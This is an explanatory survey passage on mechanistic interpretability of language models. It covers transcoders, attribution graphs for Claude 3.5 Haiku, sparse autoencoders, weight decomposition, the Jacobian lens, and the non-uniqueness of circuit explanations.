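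A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP's output vector from its input vector. The first term of the loss becomes |y − ŷ|², where y is the MLP's real output and ŷ is the transcoder's. The transcoder can therefore stand in for the MLP. The connection between an earlier feature and a later one then has a fixed strength, equal to the dot product of the direction the earlier feature writes and the direction the later one reads.

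In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. On average, 88 features were active at each token for the research model and 235 for Haiku.

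Cross-layer transcoders give results that are easier to read because their features write to several layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders show a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder merges them into features in the first layer. But it can also hide steps the model takes, as in the small logical network where a cross-layer transcoder learned the wrong algorithm. In this prompt, it hides a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features seem to reinforce each other.

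### Building an attribution graph

Substituting the transcoder for every MLP produces a replacement model, whose errors grow as they pass through the layers. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues run the original model on it and record the attention patterns, the normalisation divisors, and the difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's. They then hold the attention patterns and divisors fixed and add each difference back as an error term. On that prompt, the resulting "local" replacement model gives exactly the same logits as the original.

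This agreement is not evidence that the features are right. A transcoder that had learned nothing would produce the same agreement, because the error terms would contain the entire output of the MLPs. The important measure is the share of the computation that runs through features rather than error terms.

With attention and normalisation fixed, each feature's input is a sum. An earlier feature with activation a and connection weight w contributes a × w to that sum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Texas feature receives 3.0 from a Dallas feature, 0.5 from a feature for the word "state" and −0.3 from an error term. Its input is 3.2, and an attribution graph shows the three contributions as arrows leading to it. The full graph contains all such arrows between the prompt and the predicted token.

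Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a pruning program removes most of them. It converts the size of each arrow into a share of everything that enters the same node. It then measures the influence of one node on another by adding up every route between them, multiplying the shares along each route:

B = A + A² + A³ + …

Here A is the table of shares, A² covers routes of two arrows, and so on. The program keeps the parts of the graph that most influence the output. A graph's completeness score is roughly the share of the important nodes' inputs that comes from non-error nodes still in the graph. For one acronym prompt, a graph of 236 nodes scored 0.87. Cutting it to 55 nodes reduced the score to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 reduced it to 0.58.

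People do the final simplification by hand. Three features might respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but if the model is writing an acronym, only the word's first letter, D, matters. The researchers group such features into one "supernode". They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model may have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or through a memorised direct link between Dallas and Austin.

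In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, which activate features that promote the word "Austin". Features for the word "capital" activate features that promote capital cities in general, and these also support "Austin". There is also a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" that doesn't pass through Texas.

The researchers checked the graph against the original model by suppressing one group of features at a time. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those that promote capitals in general, and the model output other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made it output something other than a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento".

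The Sacramento answer is the most convincing evidence, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce it. Some of the other agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the intervention method holds the earlier layers at chosen values, so certain effects on features there must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mostly on changes in the model's output. They also chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the results.

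Even so, this explains only one prompt. The Oakland prompt required its own graph, although the two graphs turned out to be alike. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says such graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps, and describes software for producing them on open-weight models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since replicated and extended the method.

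### Two-digit addition

Arithmetic allows a broader explanation because researchers can try every case. Ameisen and colleagues recorded how Haiku's features respond to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, one path works out the last digit, using a feature that detects a 6 and a 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Another path estimates the size of the answer, and together they give 95.

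The model needs the step that detects a 6 and a 9 because no feature can detect a particular answer, such as 5, directly from the two numbers. Each number contributes separately to a feature's input, and the contributions are added. A feature's total input for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore equal its total input for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The model therefore needs intermediate features for particular pairs of numbers.

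Suppressing the features for the final 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the original tens digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The explanation describes the separate paths well but doesn't predict every digit correctly.

The connections between these features are the same for every sum, so this account covers a class of behaviour. Extending it to all text is much harder. Because millions of features share the residual stream, many features have strong connections in the weights even though they are never active together. Restricting the analysis to features that are active during addition removes most of these irrelevant connections.

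### What the graphs miss

Like the path expansion, attribution graphs treat the attention patterns as fixed, so they can omit the most interesting part of a computation. One test prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt". The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that the predicted "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not the induction step that located it. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, the graph doesn't show how it recognised 1945 as the right option.

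Error terms can also make up much of a graph. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model for malware in a prompt with scrambled capitals and spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. Error terms have no incoming arrows, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. They suspect that their dictionaries are too small to include every concept and work poorly on unusual text. This is a serious weakness for safety work, since attackers often use unusual text.

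The graph also leaves out features that stay off. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar people and facts suppress them. To explain why the model invented an answer, a researcher may need to know why a "can't answer" feature was inactive.

The features may also be too specific. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger dictionaries made this worse because they split general features into narrower ones. A separate problem is that training a second dictionary might not produce the same features.

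### Labels written by language models

A person labeling one feature per minute would need 57 years without a break to label 30 million. Researchers therefore have a language model write each label from the passages that activate the feature. They can score a label by giving it to a model along with new passages and having the model predict which ones activate the feature.

Ameisen and colleagues used scores from language models to compare dictionaries. Larger dictionaries scored better, and cross-layer transcoders scored better than both ordinary transcoders and single neurons. But the researchers generally found people more reliable than language models for labelling the features in their graphs.

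People also misinterpret features. In ordinary text, the feature that detects a 6 and a 9 is usually followed by an answer ending in 5, so the researchers first thought it meant "the answer ends in 5". They found the error only by checking the complete set of sums. Most features have no complete set of inputs to check.

A label can also predict when a feature is active without explaining what the feature contributes. The rules that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim had a language model write for individual weights have the same limit. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka observe that most research addresses only parts of reverse-engineering a network, and labelling is one of those parts.

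### Two tests that lowered confidence

In 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied SAEs to Pythia models and to copies of those models with random weights. Automated scoring rated the features of the random copies about as highly as those of the trained models.

This makes sense because a random network still passes along information about the current token. An SAE can find a feature for the word "Tuesday" there, and a language model can easily label it. Features from the trained models were more often abstract, but the usual scores didn't capture this difference. A high score shows that a label fits a feature, not that the feature reflects anything the model learned.

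In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team asked whether SAEs help to detect harmful intent in users' messages. The alternative was a linear probe, which takes the dot product of an activation with a single vector learned from labelled examples. Probes on the raw activations worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of message absent from their training data. Probes limited to a few SAE features did well on familiar kinds of message but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE on conversations narrowed the gap without closing it. The team then gave less priority to basic research on SAEs.

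The detector built from SAE features did worse than the probe on unfamiliar messages. It should have done better if those features were the units in which the model represents harmful intent. However, the test didn't measure whether SAEs can find properties nobody was looking for. They may be able to, whereas a probe can find only what someone has thought to label.

### Splitting the weights

SAEs and transcoders approximate a model's activations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training encodes mechanisms in the weights, researchers can look for them there instead.

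Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did this for a whole small language model, with four layers and 67 million weights. Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple ones:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + remainder

Each term responds to one direction in its input, v, and writes to one direction in its output, u. There can be more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows superposition. A second network estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how necessary each term is at each token. The training objective is to make as few terms necessary as possible while keeping the output the same when the unnecessary ones are partly or wholly removed.

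The terms must be removable in *any* combination. Suppose one term adds 2 to a logit and another subtracts 2. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed them together would wrongly count both as unnecessary. Removing only one shifts the logit by 2, which reveals the mistake. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the method tests random ones and others that an optimiser selects to do as much damage as possible.

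The researchers split 24 matrices, leaving out the embedding and unembedding. About 10,000 terms remained in use, and an average of 205 were necessary at any one token. The method also works on attention layers, where the researchers found terms that span several heads. One group, for instance, moves information forward from the previous token. As a proof of concept, the researchers edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

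Some terms seemed to do two unrelated things, depending on whether the input pointed along v or in the opposite direction. Stronger attacks also broke the decomposition. With 20 steps of optimisation to find the most damaging removals, the divergence between the decomposition's predictions and the original model's was 0.83, where zero means identical. With 160 steps, it was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks isn't necessarily desirable, but whether a term counts as unnecessary clearly depends on how hard someone searches for damaging removals.

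Of the newer methods, this one comes closest to explaining a whole language model, because it uses the same terms for every input. But the detailed circuits the researchers traced cover only particular behaviours, such as closing brackets and choosing between "his" and "her".

### Words that a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked only for the part of a model's activations that the model could put into words, and studied it mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

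Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects the final vectors at the same position and later ones. Averaging this over 1,000 prompts gives a single matrix J for each layer. For an activation h, the lens computes

lens(h) = softmax(U norm(Jh))

where norm is the final normalisation and U contains the learned vector for each token. The result is a ranked list of words that h makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Averaging over many prompts filters out effects that are peculiar to one context.

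The lens can show intermediate steps that never appear in the text. The researchers told Sonnet to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. At a token in the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in some layers, "seven" in later ones, and the rest of "crookedly" in the last few.

At any moment, only about 25 of these word directions are strongly active. Gurnee and colleagues define an activation's J-space component as the part that such a small set of directions can reproduce. To test its importance, they asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They then split the representation of another item into its J-space component, which made up only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping in the J-space component put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of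 trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder scaled to the same size.

Part of that difference comes from the method, because the lens selects directions by their effect on the model's words. The results on reasoning are more informative. According to Anthropic's summary, once a representation of "France" is in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but did badly at more complex reasoning.

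The lens therefore shows one kind of content across many prompts, but not which circuits produce it. Except in some extensions, it covers only single-token concepts, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. Most of what the model does, including grammar, happens outside the J-space.

### How much each method recovers

These methods have no common scale. The table gives the main figures for language models, together with what each one is a fraction *of*:

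| Work | What the explanation covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 (2024) | The contents of one layer, for any text | With the SAE's version spliced in, GPT-4 predicted text as well as it had after 10% of its training |
| Ameisen and colleagues, 18-layer model | All MLPs, for any text | The replacement model had the same top token on 50% of selected prompts, and the reconstruction error was 11.5% |
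| Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku | All MLPs, for any text | The reconstruction error was 21.7% |
| Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku | One prompt at a time | The graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts tried |
| Bushnaq and colleagues, 67-million-weight model | Nearly all weight matrices, for any text | With unnecessary terms wholly or partly removed, the model predicted text as well as it had after 8 to 27% of its training |
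| Gurnee and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Content that the model can put into words | The J-space component never exceeded 10% of the variance of the activations |

The 50 per cent figure comes from prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. This excludes easy tokens, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. The "quarter" is a rough estimate by the tool's builders, about prompts they chose themselves. Lindsey and colleagues write that even in the successful cases, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

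It is also easier to reproduce a model's output than the steps that produce it. Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers.

The percentages based on training compute sound worse than the corresponding drop in quality. A model makes most of its progress early in training, so a small drop in accuracy can cancel a large share of the compute. With all its terms switched on, Bushnaq and colleagues' version of the model had a loss of 2.72, against the original's 2.71, and this difference alone reduced the figure to 82 per cent. Keeping only the terms with some estimated importance raised the loss to 2.94 and reduced the figure to 12 per cent, although the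 typical probability given to the correct next token fell by about a fifth.

The comparison with GPT-4 is also loose because the OpenAI figure comes from replacing one layer of a very large model, while Bushnaq and colleagues' figures come from decomposing nearly all of a very small one. They note that such comparisons also assume that both models made similarly efficient use of their training.

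## Does a given behaviour have one correct explanation?

If several different explanations of a behaviour pass the same tests, finding one of them does not show that the model works that way. Yet papers on the internals of language models often describe "the" circuit for a behaviour, as if there were only one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists the step from "a circuit does this" to "this is *the* circuit" among the field's common gaps between evidence and claim.

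Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data can determine it uniquely. Suppose a scale shows only that two parcels together weigh 10 kilograms. They could weigh 3 and 7 or 4 and 6, and a more precise scale would not show which. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply this idea to explanations. An explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate meets the accepted criteria. To test whether current criteria narrow the candidates to one, they used networks small enough for a computer to check candidate explanations one by one.

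### Two routes to an explanation

A mechanistic explanation needs an algorithm and a location in the network for each of the algorithm's steps. Researchers can look for either one first.

Many start with the location. They search for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour by itself, then work out what each of its components does. The usual measure of success is the circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give different answers:

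circuit error = 1 − (inputs with the same answer) / (all inputs)

A circuit that agrees with the network on 98 of 100 inputs has an error of 0.02. The interpretation then has to be consistent, which means that if the labels on two neurons imply a certain value for the next neuron, its activation must match that value.

Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for its intermediate values in the activations. They test a proposed match with an interchange intervention, which swaps an internal value between two inputs. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and the proposed algorithm first computes s = a + b and then adds c. A researcher thinks a certain neuron stores s. For the input (1, 2, 3), s is 3 and the answer is 6. For (5, 2, 6), s is 7. The researcher records the neuron's activation on (5, 2, 6) and inserts it into a run on (1, 2, 3). If the proposal is right, the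 network should now compute 7 + 3 and answer 10. If the neuron stored b + c instead, the swap would give 1 + 8 = 9. The swap can therefore distinguish two algorithms that give the same answer to every ordinary input.

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. With n possible inputs there are n² pairs to try, though researchers usually test a random sample. If interventions on the algorithm always have the same effects as the matching interventions on the network, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

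### Tens of thousands of explanations for one tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in many ways. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 (OR) and that they are not both 1 (NAND), then output 1 only if both are true.

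| Search | Explanations that passed |
|---|---|
| Circuit first | 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each |
| Algorithm first | 159 perfect minimal mappings for just two candidate algorithms |

A perfect circuit has an error of zero, and a perfect mapping has an IIA of 1. The total includes only "minimal" mappings, which excludes redundant variants. In total, 45,543 interpreted circuits and 159 mappings met the field's criteria, and most of these explanations were incompatible with each other.

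A circuit from another XOR network shows how this can happen. One of its neurons has its highest activation when both inputs are 0, a lower one when one input is 1, and the lowest when both are 1. To read the neuron as a logic gate, a researcher has to choose a threshold and treat any activation above it as 1. A threshold of 0.321 makes the neuron a NOR gate, which is 1 only when both inputs are 0, while a threshold of −0.003 makes it a NAND gate. A second neuron in the same layer behaves similarly, so a researcher can call the first NAND and the second NOR, or the other way round. Both readings give a complete and consistent account of how the network computes XOR.

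The two-valued labels cause part of this ambiguity. With three-valued labels, a researcher could say that both neurons count how many inputs are 1, which would cover both readings. Some of the other competing explanations also barely differ. In the algorithm-first search, 4 of 56 formulas fitted this network perfectly, and two of these differed only in whether they labelled neurons by a gate or by its negation. But the location of a gate was ambiguous too, because under one formula either of two neurons could serve as the OR gate with an IIA of 1.

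### Do more neurons or more tasks help?

Larger networks might have fewer explanations if only a small part of each did the work. Méloux and colleagues found the opposite when they increased the width of both hidden layers from two neurons to five:

| Search | Median number of explanations, width 2 | Median, width 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first | 8 | 3,700 |

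The circuit-first counts are lower bounds, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the network. The medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

Training one network on several logic gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations per network fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then did not change significantly as more were added. A network that learns more tasks presumably has less spare capacity for alternative pathways. Language models are very large and learn many tasks, so their size would increase the number of explanations while the number of tasks would reduce it. The experiments cannot show which effect is stronger at that scale.

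Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not search the whole network, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so if the full network has one perfect circuit, it has at least 3,209.

None of these networks is a transformer, and each performed a very simple task. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not arise in language models, but argue that anyone who expects it not to should show why. That is a fair request, since researchers apply the same criteria to both kinds of network.

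### Aligning any network with any algorithm

In the XOR experiments, each logic gate had to match particular neurons. Language models often spread a concept over many neurons, so researchers first convert a layer's activations into new coordinates, using a function called an alignment map, and then match the algorithm's variables to those coordinates. The map must be invertible because, after swapping a coordinate, the researcher has to convert the result back into activations to finish the run. Distributed alignment search, a method by Geiger and colleagues, trains the map until the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts. The original version allows only linear maps that rotate or reflect the coordinates, but the definition of causal abstraction has no such restriction.

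Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction the test is empty. If the map may be arbitrarily complex, any network that solves a task can be perfectly aligned with any algorithm that solves it, under these assumptions:

| Assumption | Is it realistic? |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on | Yes, for text |
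| Different inputs give different activations in every layer | Almost surely true of randomly initialised transformers in exact arithmetic |
| In every layer, some activation would produce each possible output | May fail in theory, but seems to hold in practice |
| The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer | Likely for a large network and a reasonable algorithm |
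| The network solves the task | Usually, or nobody would study it |

The proof builds an absurd alignment map. It chooses new coordinates so that each one has a different value for every input. The value of any single coordinate therefore identifies the input, and running the algorithm on that input gives the value of any intermediate variable. Such coordinates exist because the inputs are countable and the real numbers are uncountable.

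Now suppose a researcher swaps one coordinate between two inputs. The result is usually a mixture of serial numbers that no ordinary input produces. From this mixture, it is possible to work out what the algorithm would answer after the same swap. The map can convert the mixture back into any activation not already in use, so the proof picks one that makes the network give that answer. By the third assumption, such an activation exists, and in fact there are so many that each mixture can have its own. Every swap therefore has the predicted effect. (In each layer, the spare neuron carries a record of the algorithm's earlier steps.)

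The map contains the algorithm as a gigantic table of answers. The network only has to keep the inputs distinct and be able to produce each output. Nikolaou and colleagues' result that different prompts almost surely give different final vectors makes the assumption of distinct inputs more plausible, but it also shows how little that assumption requires of a model.

### Perfect scores on untrained language models

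An existence proof like this would matter less if nobody could find such maps in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained alignment maps on models with 31 to 410 million weights from Pythia, a family of open language models. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded whether the giver was the first or second of the two people named.

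With non-linear maps, IIA reached 100 per cent on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The trained map had evidently learned to steer the activations to the right answer. Models with random weights violate the theorem's last assumption, so in practice the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

The choice of map also changed the conclusions about trained networks. In a small network that compared pairs of vectors, linear maps had much lower IIA in the third layer than in the first, which would suggest that the relevant variables are easier to find in earlier layers. The difference disappeared with non-linear maps.

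### Restricting the alignment map

An obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, and the experiments give this some support. The Pythia model with 410 million weights began to do the name task at about training step 3,000. Linear maps reached high IIA only as the model improved, while the most complex map had near-perfect IIA throughout, even before training. IIA is therefore more useful with linear maps, because it helps show whether the model has learned the task.

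Restricting the search to linear maps is justified only if the model stores the relevant variables linearly. A linear search could still find the circle of weekdays, because a linear map can pick out the plane that contains it. The small recurrent networks that stored positions by magnitude would be harder, and researchers using a linear search might wrongly conclude that the networks' algorithm was absent. Researchers also cannot use a linear search to test whether representations are linear, since the method assumes that they are. Sutter and colleagues add that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even linear maps may learn part of the task themselves.

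Another option is to allow any map but penalise complexity. A lookup table for every possible text would then incur too large a penalty to pass for a good explanation. The experiments also support this approach. Only the most complex map worked at every stage of training, but maps with one or two layers also worked by the end of training. It is therefore informative to compare how complex a map must be for a trained network and for a random one.

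There is no agreed standard for how much IIA must improve to justify a more complex map. If a linear map has an IIA of 90 per cent and a two-layer map 99 per cent, someone has to decide whether the nine-point gain justifies the extra layer. Researchers had the same debate about how complex a probe may be and, according to Sutter and colleagues, never settled it.

An easier safeguard is to test the map on inputs unlike those it was trained on. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. It had worked on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the failure. The safeguard works only if the researcher thinks to hold out the right kind of input.

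All three measures deal with maps that are too powerful, but they do not make explanations unique. Méloux and colleagues matched gates directly to groups of neurons, without a flexible map, and still found 159 perfect mappings.

### Interventions that open a dormant pathway

Even a linear swap can have the predicted effect for the wrong reason. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned of an "interpretability illusion", in which changing part of an activation affects the output through a pathway the model does not normally use.

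Suppose, as a toy example, that an activation has two entries. The first is 1 if a noun is plural and −1 if it is singular, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 on ordinary text, but if it were 1, a later layer would write a plural verb. The model normally gets whether the noun is singular or plural from somewhere else. The activation is (−1, 0) for "dog" and (1, 0) for "dogs".

A researcher now swaps the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1). For "dog" this component is (−0.5, −0.5), and for "dogs" it is (0.5, 0.5). Replacing one with the other gives

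(−1, 0) − (−0.5, −0.5) + (0.5, 0.5) = (0, 1)

The second entry is now 1, so the model writes a plural verb. The swap had the same effect it would have if the diagonal stored whether the noun is singular or plural. But in an ordinary run, neither entry affects the verb.

Wu and colleagues, who had used distributed alignment search on a model with 7 billion weights, replied to Makelov and colleagues in 2024. According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu and colleagues argued that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that what counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. They also pointed out that an explanation found with the method still predicts the effects of interventions and lets people control the model. Méloux and colleagues consider the dispute resolved once each side states what it wants from an explanation.

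That seems right for the example. Someone who only wants to steer the model can use the diagonal to control the verb, but it is a false account of how the model chooses the verb when nobody intervenes. It can help to tell these cases apart if we check whether a swap creates activations that never occur on ordinary text, such as the 1 in the second entry.

*Position* (2026) notes that activation patching, the general name for these swaps, depends on the assumptions that there are no dormant circuits, that the chosen components account for every causal pathway, and that the measured behaviour reflects the property of interest. Papers that use the method often leave these assumptions unstated, and *Position* calls on researchers to disclose them.

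### Different circuits in the same language model

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can run the same search several times and compare the results. Makou, Niu and colleagues did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of random words, a task much like the test for induction heads. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data and added a mixed condition. Three searches per condition in each model gave 75 circuits.

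The search program, ACDC, tests connections one at a time and removes those that hardly affect the output. The circuits it found for rare words had more connections than those for common words, and some of the connections were different. But connections that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency band also helped with words from the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Internal values could also be swapped between bands. Repeated searches within a single band also gave different circuits that worked equally well. The differences between the circuits for rare and common words therefore may not mean that the models copy rare words by a special method.

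Makou and colleagues think this happens because the models contain redundant connections. If either of two connections is enough, ACDC can remove one but must then keep the other, and tiny differences in the data determine which one it removes. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules, depending on a cue. The circuits in those transformers differed both in their connections and in what they did.

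When testing a circuit, many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in it, including connections that the search rejected. In Makou and colleagues' experiments, this raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so very different circuits would all have seemed to work.

The results also depend on the search method. EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate how important each connection is, found circuits that recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the larger models' accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79 to 99 per cent. But some differences between circuits are not artefacts. Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues on another task, in which different sentence patterns led to systematically different circuits.

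Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studies single neurons, starting from a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company. Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but removing 18 neurons changed its answer to "Simba", the intermediate step towards the right answer. Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. The demonstration shows that the 18 neurons matter, but not whether all of them are needed or whether removing a different set would have the same effect.

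Yavuz tested similar two-step questions on three smaller models, choosing 12 neurons for each question and model. He gave these neurons the activations they have when the model is asked only for the intermediate step. In 28 of 32 cases, the model preferred the intermediate answer. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so he could try them all. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets that shared no neurons were each enough to change the preference.

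Such alternatives were more common when the model favoured the right answer by a small margin (13 of 15 cases) than when it did so by a larger one (4 of 13). The samples are small, and Yavuz chose the dividing line between small and larger margins after seeing some of the data. He measured the preference from the logits and did not check what text the models would write with the non-overlapping subsets. He also did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons, so it is unknown whether that group has such alternatives.

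### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

If the features found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the model's own units, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random initial weights. For an MLP in the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, SAEs with about 131,000 features shared only 30 per cent of them. SAEs with the usual penalty on active features learned more consistent features across runs than the newer kind, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

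Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the stable features, the ones that reappear, carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface details of the text.

They also offer a reason for part of the instability. Suppose a model stores a property in a plane rather than along a single direction. One SAE might describe this plane with directions running north and east, and another with directions running north-east and north-west. The two pairs have no direction in common, but they describe the same plane. In an artificial model with known features, Gerasimov and colleagues showed that separate training runs can recover the same small group of dimensions even when the individual features cannot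 be identified.

This is a positive but partial result about identifiability. Makou and colleagues' circuits also shared a core that was much more stable than the complete list of connections. In both cases, researchers recovered something reproducible by asking for less detail. But explanations in terms of subspaces are harder to read, because a plane has no natural list of separate concepts. Stronger guarantees may require stronger assumptions. Méloux and colleagues compare the search for mechanisms to causal representation learning, which tries to recover hidden causes from data. Uniqueness there may depend on constraints that real systems do not meet.

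### Adding more tests

If one criterion admits too many explanations, researchers can require an explanation to meet several independent ones. In another experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The effect carried over to rephrased and new questions. But when he replaced the neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals, almost nothing changed, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The neurons supplied something the model needed to answer, but this last test showed no sign that they stored anything about a particular city, a possibility the earlier tests had left open.

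Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter criterion, closer to the full theory of causal abstraction, which would require an explanation to account for every part of the network it leaves out. This would exclude many of their XOR circuits, but it is a very high standard. All current explanations of large language models are partial, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that causal abstraction is hard to apply to partial or imperfect explanations because it is all or nothing.

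Choosing the simplest explanation that passes the tests is not enough to identify a single correct one. In the XOR experiments, this still left more than one circuit, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. More tests reduce the number of candidates but do not guarantee that only one will remain.

### Accepting more than one explanation

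Perhaps a single correct explanation is the wrong goal. Classical mechanics has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. Researchers could likewise accept every explanation that predicts a model's behaviour and allows them to control it.

The comparison works only as far as the explanations make the same predictions. The two formulations of mechanics agree in every case, but two circuits may agree only on the prompts used to find them. For example, many of Drori's pronoun circuits passed their test by using a shortcut that the full model does not use. A researcher who accepted any circuit with a good score could therefore have predicted errors that the model does not make.

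A researcher can cause a behaviour by activating any one pathway that produces it, even a dormant one, but preventing the behaviour requires blocking every such pathway. If two groups of neurons can each produce the same answer, disabling one may not change the answer, however well that group explains it on its own.

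## What limits on explanation have been proved?

Researchers have proved limits concerning the computation needed to find explanations and guarantees, and the length of a complete description. To show that a model never behaves in a certain way, someone has to establish a fact about all of its possible inputs. No theorem of computer science makes this impossible for a model with fixed weights and a maximum input length, although people sometimes say that one does.

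### Why Rice's theorem does not apply

People usually have Rice's theorem in mind. In 1953 Henry Rice showed that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the function the program computes has a given property, such as returning 7 for at least one input, unless all such functions have the property or none do. The difficulty comes from programs that accept inputs of any length and may run forever. If a program has not returned 7 so far, there is no general way to tell whether it ever will.

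A forward pass always finishes, and the number of possible inputs is finite, so a checker could answer any question about the model's outputs by running it on every input. Such questions become undecidable only for an idealised transformer that may write an unlimited number of tokens, because it can simulate any Turing machine.

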